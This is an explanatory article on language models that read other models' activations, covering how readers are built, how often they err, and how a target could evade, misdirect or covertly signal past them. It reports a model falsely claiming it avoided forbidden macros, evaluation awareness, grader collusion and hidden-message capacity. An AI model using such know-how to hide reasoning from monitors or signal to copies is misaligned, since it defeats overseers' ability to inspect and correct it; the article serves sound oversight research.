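# Covert signalling and evasion against language models that read activations

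## What is a language-model reader of activations, and how could one be misled?

A language-model reader of activations is a language model that takes in another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and describes in text what they represent. Researchers build readers because a model's written output can leave out things it has computed, such as that the conversation looks like a safety test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used readers to audit new models before release. The method assumes that the activations are in a form the reader can describe correctly. If something alters them, on purpose or by accident, the reader's description may omit what matters, state something false, or carry a message that only another party can decode.

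### Activations, probes and the logit lens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does the same kind of calculation with its own learned weights. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. These vectors contain the information the model has computed from the text so far, but that information is not labelled.

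Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. Researchers often freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA, so two fine-tunes of one model can share almost all their weights.

Older tools for reading activations extract one kind of fact at a time. To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then trains a small classifier, usually linear, to tell them apart. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an activation from the middle of the model, as if the last layer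 had already run, and lists the most likely tokens.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of both probes and vocabulary projections. A probe covers only categories fixed in advance, and projections onto the vocabulary lose much of their accuracy in early layers. Both tools output only a class probability or a few tokens, whereas an investigator would like an explanation.

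*Patchscopes* was an early attempt to have a language model explain activations. The researchers ran a model on one prompt, copied a hidden state, and used it to replace a hidden state in a second prompt, which asked the model to describe or repeat whatever was at that position. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced "Great Britain" from an early layer, then "the Great Depression", and Alexander only from later layers. The method needed no training. Later in 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model for this task on examples that each pair an activation with a question and a written answer. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on a much wider mix of such examples and called the resulting readers activation oracles.

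### How an activation oracle works

Suppose an auditor suspects that the model under inspection, called the target model, is keeping a word secret. The auditor runs the target model on an ordinary prompt and saves its activations from one layer at a few token positions. We call one of these vectors h.

The oracle is usually a copy of the same model with an adapter of its own. It receives a separate prompt with three parts: the number of the layer that h came from, one placeholder token for each saved activation (Karvonen and colleagues used a question mark), and a question in plain English, such as "What is the secret word?" The target's text does not appear in the prompt. The oracle starts to process its prompt in the normal way, and after its second layer it has a hidden state r at the placeholder position. The software then changes r into

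r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing h by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖r‖ gives that direction the same length as the hidden state already there. The remaining layers run on the sum, and the oracle writes its answer. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector instead of overwriting r because, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, recount, overwriting made the vectors at these positions grow by about five orders of magnitude during training. One consequence of the formula is that the length of h never reaches the oracle. Anything that a target expressed in length alone would be lost at this step.

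An untrained copy does poorly at this task, so the oracle needs training examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used three sources. The first is conversations in which the target had a system prompt (standing instructions, such as to talk like a pirate). The oracle is given activations from the conversation and answers questions about the instructions or the behaviour they produce. The second is seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes/no questions such as whether a review is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts up to twenty tokens just before or just after the saved activations. Any text supplies its own answers, so this source can grow without human labelling. The full set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on a single high-end GPU.

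The oracle was trained only on activations from the original target, before any further fine-tuning, and tested on copies fine-tuned to conceal something. On models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. On models following concealed instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle can therefore extract information that appears nowhere in the text, but it often fails. It also rarely declines to answer, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) found that the answers tend to be vague or, when the user asks for detail, confidently wrong. A fluent, specific claim that the activation does not support is called a confabulation.

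### How a natural language autoencoder works

Supervised training is limited because nobody knows the right description for most of what an activation contains, so nobody can write the training examples. The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from the code. An NLA uses an English description in place of the code (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

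Two models do the work, both derived from the target. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt containing a special token, and the software replaces that token's embedding with the activation h, scaled by a constant. The verbaliser then writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with a constant shift turns its activation at the final token into an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training pushes down the average squared distance between the two:

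L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average is over activations from a large body of text and the descriptions that the verbaliser samples for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one, so its original length has no effect here, just as it has none in the oracle.

Raw error is hard to interpret, so they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

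Here h̄ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always guesses h̄. An FVE of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than this guess, 1 means that it is perfect, and 0.7 means that its error is 30% of the guess's error. FVE measures how well the vector can be reconstructed from the description, not whether a person who reads the description would form true beliefs about the vector.

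Training from plain copies of the target did not work. The verbaliser had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word embedding, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the snippet. The instruction asks for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, so the summaries are partly Opus 4.5's guesses about the target's internal processing. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone brings FVE to around 0.3 or 0.4.

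The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. Descriptions with lower reconstruction error get higher rewards, and the update makes them more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser's wording from drifting too far. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen GPUs. Others have since repeated this training at smaller scale. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B, with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

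The loss has no term for truth or readability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and report that in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Chalnev likewise notes that the reward goes to whatever text puts the reconstructor into a state like the original one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds that the loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation, so it doesn't require a description to rule out a false account that resembles the true one. NLA explanations read as English because training starts from English and the penalty keeps them close to it.

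An oracle and an NLA therefore suit different jobs. The oracle answers a specific question, which is convenient, but it can also use the question to guess a plausible answer. The NLA gets no question, so it may report something no one thought to ask about. It also takes more compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

### What readers have been used for

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the fullest public example. Anthropic's system card for the model, the safety report published with its release, describes a reader fine-tuned from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. The card calls it an "activation oracle", but it produced 256 tokens of free text per activation and did not take questions as input. Anthropic later described it as an NLA.

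In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The reader's explanations mentioned Russian at a point in one such message where nothing yet suggested a Russian speaker. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations named the eventual language long before the model wrote any of it. This pattern made the auditors suspect faulty training data, so they searched for it and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

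Another case shows how much interpretation a reader's output can need. The auditors rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Just after this false statement, the reader produced phrases about a deceptive response, which suggests deliberate deception. An attribution graph, a separate method that estimates which internal features caused an output, indicated that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then reported its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch as it wrote but had not planned to deceive.

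Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a simulated scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the NLA explanations described the situation as constructed. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations showed such awareness 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations. No one can check these numbers against the model's actual beliefs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the measure moved in the expected direction when they made the test prompts more realistic or steered the model's internal sense of being tested up or down.

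In a more controlled exercise, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and no access to the training data, and in under 3% with other tools. Other groups now routinely use oracles in their experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to test whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies one to models that deny having a hidden goal.

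In most of these uses, the investigator turns to the reader because the target's own words may be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser may be more trustworthy because its training rewards a full description of the activation, so its reports may be honest even when the target's would not be. The argument has some force, since the verbaliser is not rewarded for the target's performance on its task. But it covers only the activations the verbaliser was trained on, and gives no assurance about activations that have, for whatever reason, come to look like something else.

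### Evasion, misdirection and covert signalling

A case from the audit of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates the possible failures, although the reader worked in this case. The instructions forbade macros, but the model used one and added a variable to its script declaring that it had not. NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model did not write this anywhere in its output.

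If the same plan is present in the activations but the explanation mentions only a script and its variables, this is evasion when the omission results from how the activations were shaped. Two ordinary faults can cause the same omission without any shaping. The information may be missing from the activation that the auditor picked. In the Haiku 3.5 exercise, for example, explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention the hidden motive at all. Or the reader itself may be unable to report certain concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies concepts that fine-tuned oracles fail to put into words even though the activation may contain them. To establish evasion, a researcher therefore needs independent evidence that the information is there, typically from a probe, and evidence that the reader would have reported it without the shaping. Work on simpler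 monitors uses the related term "obfuscated activation" for an activation that a monitor scores as free of a concept although the concept is present.

Misdirection means shaping the activations so that the reader reports something false, for instance that the model is checking the script against the instructions. A false report counts as misdirection only once it has been traced to the activation, because readers also produce false statements on their own. Anthropic's post on activation oracles gives the example of a target that has picked up several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and attribute it to the target. The reader's training can also cause false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that was given a warm start on implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3%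 of its statements were still implausible, although it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA and the target had not been altered.

Covert signalling, by contrast, can succeed even when the overseer's reader makes no mistake. The activations or the explanations carry a message that the intended receiver can decode and the overseer does not notice. For example, every sentence of an explanation might be accurate while the choice between two synonyms encodes a message. To demonstrate covert signalling, a study therefore has to show both that the receiver can decode the message and that the overseer misses it.

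### Who could be sending to whom

Denamganaï borrows a simple model of signalling from the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees some state of the world and sends a message, a listener acts on it, and both gain when the action fits the state. In Lewis's account, the meaning of a message is just the convention that the two settle into. Such a convention can form without either party wanting a secret language, or wanting anything at all.

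The most direct pair of sender and receiver is the target and the overseer's reader. The target's activations are the message, and the reader's report is the response. Evasion and misdirection occur in this pair, and they mislead the reader.

In an NLA, the verbaliser sends a message to the reconstructor, and the human overseer reads it along the way. The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together for a shared reward, much like the sender and receiver in Lewis's signalling game. They could therefore develop wording that the reconstructor decodes differently from how a person would read it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls this a co-adapted private code. The test for such a code is to swap in a reconstructor that was not trained with this verbaliser. The code can develop without any involvement from the target model.

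The remaining pair is the target and another copy of itself. The copy might receive activations directly, or it might see only a reader's explanations of them, for example if it works as an automated auditor. The reader may itself be such a copy, since developers commonly build readers from the model they inspect. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card raises a similar concern about written transcripts, which is that a Claude model grading another Claude model might collude with it, "intentionally or accidentally". It reports a test in which graders scored the same transcripts under different labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more favourable scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The test measured favouritism towards a label rather than coded messages, but it shows that shared identity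 can bias a judge without any signal from the model it judges.

### Who could do the shaping

An outside attacker who can add text to the target model's input influences every activation computed from that text. If the attacker also has the weights of an open model, they can search for inputs that have a chosen effect on a monitor. In this case, only the attacker intends to mislead the monitor.

Someone who fine-tunes the target has more influence over what the reader sees, because changed weights alter the activations on every input. This can cause problems even when nobody intends to mislead the reader. Readers often train on the original model and then inspect fine-tuned versions of it, whose activations differ slightly from those the reader has seen, as *Telling FIBS* notes for its own oracle. Readers have still recovered some information in the cases examined so far. In *Selecting The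 Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalisers applied unchanged to models fine-tuned to conceal a word still stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. However, those models had only learned to keep the word out of their text. Nobody had trained them against a reader, which would be a harder test.

Training can shape a model's activations to mislead a reader without anyone intending it. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a reader's report mentions deception, the model can recover the reward by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way that the reader describes as something else. Both earn the same reward. A developer who used a reader's reports to filter training data or to choose between versions of a model would create a weaker pressure of the same kind. Such pressure can also enter by mistake, as has happened with text. Anthropic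 tries to keep its models' written reasoning out of the reward so that the reasoning stays informative, but the Opus 4.6 system card reports that a technical error let it in for less than 0.01% of cases.

Last, the target model itself might mislead the reader. People who worry about deceptive AI usually have this scenario in mind, and it has the most requirements. The model would need a reason to hide or to signal. It would need to know or guess that a reader is at work, and roughly what the reader responds to. It would also need activation control, the ability to change its own activations in a requested direction, and would have to use it without disrupting the computation those activations carry out. To signal to a copy of itself, it would also have to share a convention with the copy that the two may never have had a chance to practise. The other routes require none of this, so showing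 that a reader can be fooled is not by itself evidence that a model would try to fool one.

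## How often are readers wrong when nothing is being hidden?

Readers omit things and make false claims even when nobody has trained the target model to hide anything. Before blaming the target for a bad report, an auditor needs to know how often the same reader would have produced one anyway. The error rate varies with the reader, the kind of claim and the activation, but errors are common. The specific claims that an auditor would most like to use are less reliable than general ones.

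### Which claims hold up

Claims about the text that the target was processing are the easiest to check, since an auditor can compare them with the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages of ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then listed the factual claims in each explanation, sorted them by how specific they were and checked them against the passage. Claims about themes matched the passage more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. Haiku 4.5's judgments were generally reliable, with occasional errors.

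Most of the false claims were nearly right. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Errors like this are harder to catch than random ones because they fit the context. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were somewhat more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check any single claim.

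More training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims roughly flat. In smaller models, training may even make the problem worse. Denamganaï cites a result from *How robust are natural language autoencoders* in which a judge rated 21% of an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B NLA's claims plausible before reinforcement learning and only 7.6% afterwards. That judge also considered whether claims were plausible about the world in general, so these figures are not comparable with those for Opus 4.6.

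Changing what the training rewards seems to reduce false claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that most named entities in explanations of Qwen3.6-27B were false, and that an extra reward for factual accuracy made the NLA more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. The reward only checks for exact matches with the text, so it may also encourage the NLA to copy. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reduced false claims with a modified training recipe, but found that some capabilities plateaued or declined after early gains.

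All these figures are for claims about the input text. Nobody has an equivalent figure for claims about what the target is doing with that text, which are usually the ones that matter in an audit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of an explanation containing two claims, that an activation is linked to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. To test the second, a researcher would have to alter the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted.

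### When a correct answer only repeats the text

Even a true report can mislead about what the reader can do. Activations carry a lot of information about nearby words, and readers learn to recover it. In about 600,000 of the million training examples for the released activation oracles, the task is to produce words just before or after the activation. An oracle can therefore answer a question about the target's internal state by paraphrasing the surrounding text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. If the target has just written about modular arithmetic and then writes "Wait", an oracle may answer that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, which anyone could have guessed from the transcript.

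A longer account of the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes several tests in which the nearby text did not contain the answer. In one, the target, Qwen3-32B, received a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers inserted the same words into its reasoning either way and gave the oracle only the activations on those words. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete.

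The oracle did no better at arithmetic. When asked which number the target was about to produce, it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. In another test, the target changed its answer to match a user's stated preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's best AUC for recognising these cases was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, which probably inflated the score.

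At 2,300 points where the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning, about 10% of the oracle's explanations of why were both specific and correct. About 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. The researchers then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 examples without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, each time by restating a word from just before those tokens.

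An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them, and Jakkli and colleagues recommend this comparison as a standard check. They did find some sensitivity to internal state, since the oracle detected a slight push towards talking like a pirate before a language model could see any change in the target's text.

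NLAs also invert some of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found explanations that copied sentences word for word from the context, although an explanation of under 500 tokens cannot reproduce a longer context in full. A reader that relies on nearby text will tend to miss what the target has computed but not written, even if the target has not tried to hide it.

### Vague answers and misplaced confidence

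Counting false answers also understates how often oracles fail, because many answers are too vague to be false. In the same tests, 49.4% of responses to 77 probes were generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". When the oracle was more specific, it was often wrong. It described a problem about arranging plates as one about the letters in "BANANA", and it mentioned eggs laid by two hens when the question was about ice cubes in a frying pan.

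Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw similar behaviour in oracles they trained themselves. When asked about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Simple changes to a question's wording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. The researchers found the oracles' errors harder to recognise than those of NLAs.

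Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles can indicate when they are guessing, using targets that hint at a secret word. Their four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, named the word in 17% to 65% of samples. None of the oracles gave confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, that usefully separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and one gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. For a target hiding the word "blue", that oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer.

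Sampling twenty answers and counting how many agreed worked much better. In the "blue" example, agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. The best results came from giving the oracle a list of twenty candidate words and measuring the probability it assigned to each. On some oracles this more than doubled accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues think that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the real answer. An oracle may therefore detect the hidden word and still fail to write it. The choice of layer can matter just as much. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the target and 6% with activations from halfway.

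### The right conversation but the wrong account

An auditor might tolerate many false claims in a reader's text if the text still helped the auditor distinguish a true account of the target from a false one. Denamganaï tested whether it did for two target models, using 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. Each target already had a publicly released NLA.

For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then made up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. For example, one true account described a user creating a "reality-shifting adventure", and a false version changed this to a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï kept a false version only if its new words were absent from the conversation and a judge given the transcript preferred the true account in either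 order. A second language model, acting as the monitor, read the NLA explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

The score is the share of rivals that the monitor ranks below the true account, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. But a monitor can sometimes spot the true account from its wording alone, since the others are edits of it. To measure this, Denamganaï gave the monitor the same accounts with an explanation from a different conversation. The resulting score is the floor, and the gain is

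gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the monitor scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one. The right explanation therefore added 0.052, about 12% of the 0.437 between the wrong-explanation score and a perfect score of 1. Without that comparison, 0.615 would have looked like a much stronger result.

An easier version of the test replaced the rivals with true accounts of other conversations, so the monitor only had to find the right conversation. The table gives the gains on both tests for each kind of text the monitor reads.

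| Text that the monitor reads | Finding the right conversation | Rejecting false rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle's description, Gemma | 60% | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens tokens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |

Denamganaï also tried monitors that compared accounts using the NLA's reconstructor or a linear probe. These two and the language-model monitor gained 58% to 74% at finding the right conversation for Qwen. Against false rival accounts, the reconstructor and the probe gained about 18%, but almost all of this disappeared when a paraphrase replaced the true account, so they had mostly responded to its wording. The language-model monitor kept its small gain, at 12% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma, and still gained 92% when given the transcript.

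This difference makes sense given the NLA's training loss, which does not penalise a description for also fitting a similar but false account. Two accounts that differ in one claim are nearly the same text, and Denamganaï conjectures that the reconstructor may therefore turn them into nearly the same vector. A private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor does not explain the result, since both NLAs failed but only one showed signs of such a code.

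The near-perfect transcript score needs some caution, because a judge with the same transcript had already filtered the rivals. It is also unclear how much of the missing detail is due to the NLA, since the probe recovered little of it either. A single activation may not contain that detail in an accessible form. The oracle received only the instruction "Describe this text." and might have done better with a specific question.

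### Information that a probe finds and a reader misses

Denamganaï's other experiment was about something that the activation did contain. The two targets answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. They answered each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's opinion or metadata that gave an answer. If the target switched to the suggested option, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the same hint pointed to the option that the target had already chosen. In both cases the transcript shows a hint followed by the suggested letter, so only the run without a hint reveals the difference.

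A linear probe could partly tell the two apart from the activation just before the answer. Its AUCs on the two question sets were 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Denamganaï chose this position because the Qwen probe worked best there out of nine positions, so the Qwen figures are probably a little high. The Gemma probe used the same position without another search.

At that position, none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and that an answer was due. NLA explanations improved monitors' judgments of whether the hint had caused the answer by at most 8%, and text from the oracle or the logit lens improved them by at most 5%. These figures include tests that used only hints pointing to wrong options, because a monitor able to answer the questions correctly could otherwise attribute a wrong answer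 to the hint.

When Denamganaï read Qwen's activations at the end of the hint, the explanations echoed the hint's content whether or not it later changed the answer. The NLA thus picked up the hint where Qwen was reading it, but not where it was affecting the decision.

These were ordinary released models that nobody had trained to hide anything from a reader, and the answer format didn't let them mention a hint. If Qwen had been suspected of deception, the same result could easily have looked like evasion.

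Readers can miss even what the target writes openly. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the reader's explanations of tokens right next to those words did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure also wrongly flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

### How much does silence tell an auditor?

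Suppose a reader names a concept at 20% of the positions where the activation contains it, and never names it elsewhere. The verbalisers in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* had hit rates around 20% for a concealed word.

If the concept is present, the reader misses it at any one position 80% of the time. An auditor who started at 50% confidence that the concept was present should therefore drop only to 44% after one report that omits it. With ten independent positions, the chance that every report omits a concept that is present is about 11% (0.8^10), and ten such reports would lower the auditor's confidence to about 10%. If the reader's hit rate were 5% instead of 20%, all ten reports would still miss the concept 60% of the time.

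Real positions are not independent. Neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, the target's attention draws on the same earlier tokens for all of them, and the reader has the same weaknesses at each position. Suppose the reader names the concept at 40% of positions in half of all transcripts and never in the other half, perhaps because the concept takes a form there that the reader cannot put into words. The average is still 20%, but the chance that ten reports from one transcript all omit the concept is about 50% instead of 11%. In the hint test, hundreds of explanations in a row left out the same thing, so adding more would not have made the omission more informative.

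Sampling several explanations of one activation has the same limitation. It reduces chance variation in the reader's wording but cannot reveal a concept that the reader never expresses. Testing many different transcripts known to contain the concept, and counting each transcript once, would give a better estimate. Denamganaï does this in the lineup experiment by treating each conversation, rather than each account, as an independent observation.

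### What a bad report can show about intent

One false detail in an NLA explanation is very weak evidence that the target meant to mislead anyone, because many of the specific claims in NLA explanations of ordinary text are inaccurate. A missing report is equally weak evidence of hiding, but it doesn't show that the target is hiding nothing either. An oracle that misses a secret word in most samples will do so whether or not the target is trying to conceal the word from oracles.

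An auditor can learn more from a change in the error rate. To measure one, the auditor needs to run the same reader on similar transcripts from the target and from a comparison model or condition where there is no reason to suspect shaping. The auditor also needs a probe or other independent evidence that the concept is equally present in both. If the reader names the concept less often in one of them, the activations have probably changed in a way that affects the reader. Ordinary fine-tuning could also cause this, so the drop alone would not show that the target intended it. Evidence of intent would have to link the drop to something the target knew or wanted, for example by showing that it occurs only when the target has been told about the reader.

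Such a drop could be hard to notice. An auditor would need about 200 independent positions from each condition to detect a fall from 20% to 10% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection). In any one transcript, a target that suppressed half of the reader's mentions of a concept would therefore look much like a target with an unreliable reader.

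## How much could a hidden state carry without the reader reporting it?

An activation can hold far more information than a reader can report. Even in a small model, one activation could encode tens of thousands of bits, whereas an explanation in ordinary English holds roughly two thousand. Most of what a reader leaves out would not interest an auditor, and a target could probably use only a small part of the capacity for a hidden message. But even a very short message can matter, since one bit is enough to encode whether the model classifies its situation as a test.

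### Covert channels

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode some of the data in its bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also signal by switching between calculating and using the disk, which another program on the same machine can detect as changes in speed.

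Lampson used the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for communication, such as the machine's speed, and treated the bill as a legitimate channel used for another purpose. An activation resembles the machine's speed, because the model computes it for its own next step. People expect to read a reader's explanation, so it is more like the bill. Lampson also noted that a suitable code can send a message reliably through any such effect, however faint, though perhaps very slowly. Closing every such path can take a lot of resources, so a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much gets through.

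The prisoners' problem, which Simmons posed in 1984, adds someone who watches the channel. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their messages and will act at the first sign of a hidden one. They therefore have to use steganography, hiding the plan in messages that look innocent. Here the target is one prisoner, the intended receiver is the other, and the overseer with a reader is the warden.

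The capacity of a channel is the largest number of bits per use that a sender can transmit with an arbitrarily low error rate. One bit can answer one yes/no question, and k bits can distinguish 2^k messages.

### How much fits in one vector

The simplest upper limit comes from counting the values that a vector can take. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, do this for a vector of 2,048 numbers, the size used in a Llama model with one billion parameters. With 16 bits for each number, the limit is

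2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one takes log₂(128,256) ≈ 16.97 bits. The vector could therefore specify about 1,931 tokens. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters uses 16,384 numbers per vector, so its limit is eight times higher.

Kuratov and colleagues then tested how much text a real model could recover from one vector. They froze the model, put a new adjustable vector in front of each text, and changed the vector step by step until the model predicted the text correctly. A text counted as recovered if the model got at least 99% of its tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens each time.

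Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. The one-billion-parameter model, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, could reproduce up to 512. These token counts overstate how much the vector held, because a language model can predict much of an ordinary book without it. The researchers therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed, and repeated the test with random words.

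| Model | Book text recovered | Bits from the vector | Random words recovered | Bits from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 396 | 65 tokens | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 2,120 | 316 tokens | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 | 792 tokens | 4,541 |

For the Llama models, using random words roughly halves the number of tokens a vector can carry but hardly changes the number of bits, so bits are the better measure of capacity. For the model whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, 2,120 bits is about 6% of the limit from counting.

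A target could not expect to get even this much into a working hidden state. The experiment shows that one vector can steer a language model through a long text, but not that a language model can produce such a vector. The researchers fitted each vector to a text they already had, over many steps, by checking how the frozen model responded. A target computes each activation once and cannot try alternatives. Its hidden state also has to support its next prediction, whereas the fitted vectors had no other purpose. And nobody was inspecting the fitted vectors, so they did not have to look normal.

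### How much the explanation can hold

NLA explanations have fewer than 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,256, each token can carry at most 16.97 bits, so an explanation can carry at most about 8,500 bits. It could reach that limit only if its tokens were random, and English is much more predictable. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiment, book text averaged about three to four bits per token, so 500 tokens of similar prose would carry about 1,500 to 2,000 bits.

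Not everything in an explanation concerns the activation. The verbaliser samples its words with some randomness, so two explanations of the same activation will differ in ways that carry no information about the target. An explanation can therefore only summarise a large activation, and will leave out most of it.

There is also a limit on what the explanation can reveal about any particular fact. Let Y be the fact, such as whether the target expects a test, h the activation, and Z the explanation. The mutual information I(Y;h) is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Y. Denamganaï applies a standard result, the data-processing inequality:

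I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h)

The verbaliser receives only the activation h, so its explanation Z adds no information about Y once h is known. Together, h and Z therefore provide exactly I(Y;h) information about Y. They must also provide at least as much as Z alone, so I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h). The difference between the two sides is the information about Y that is in the activation but missing from the explanation.

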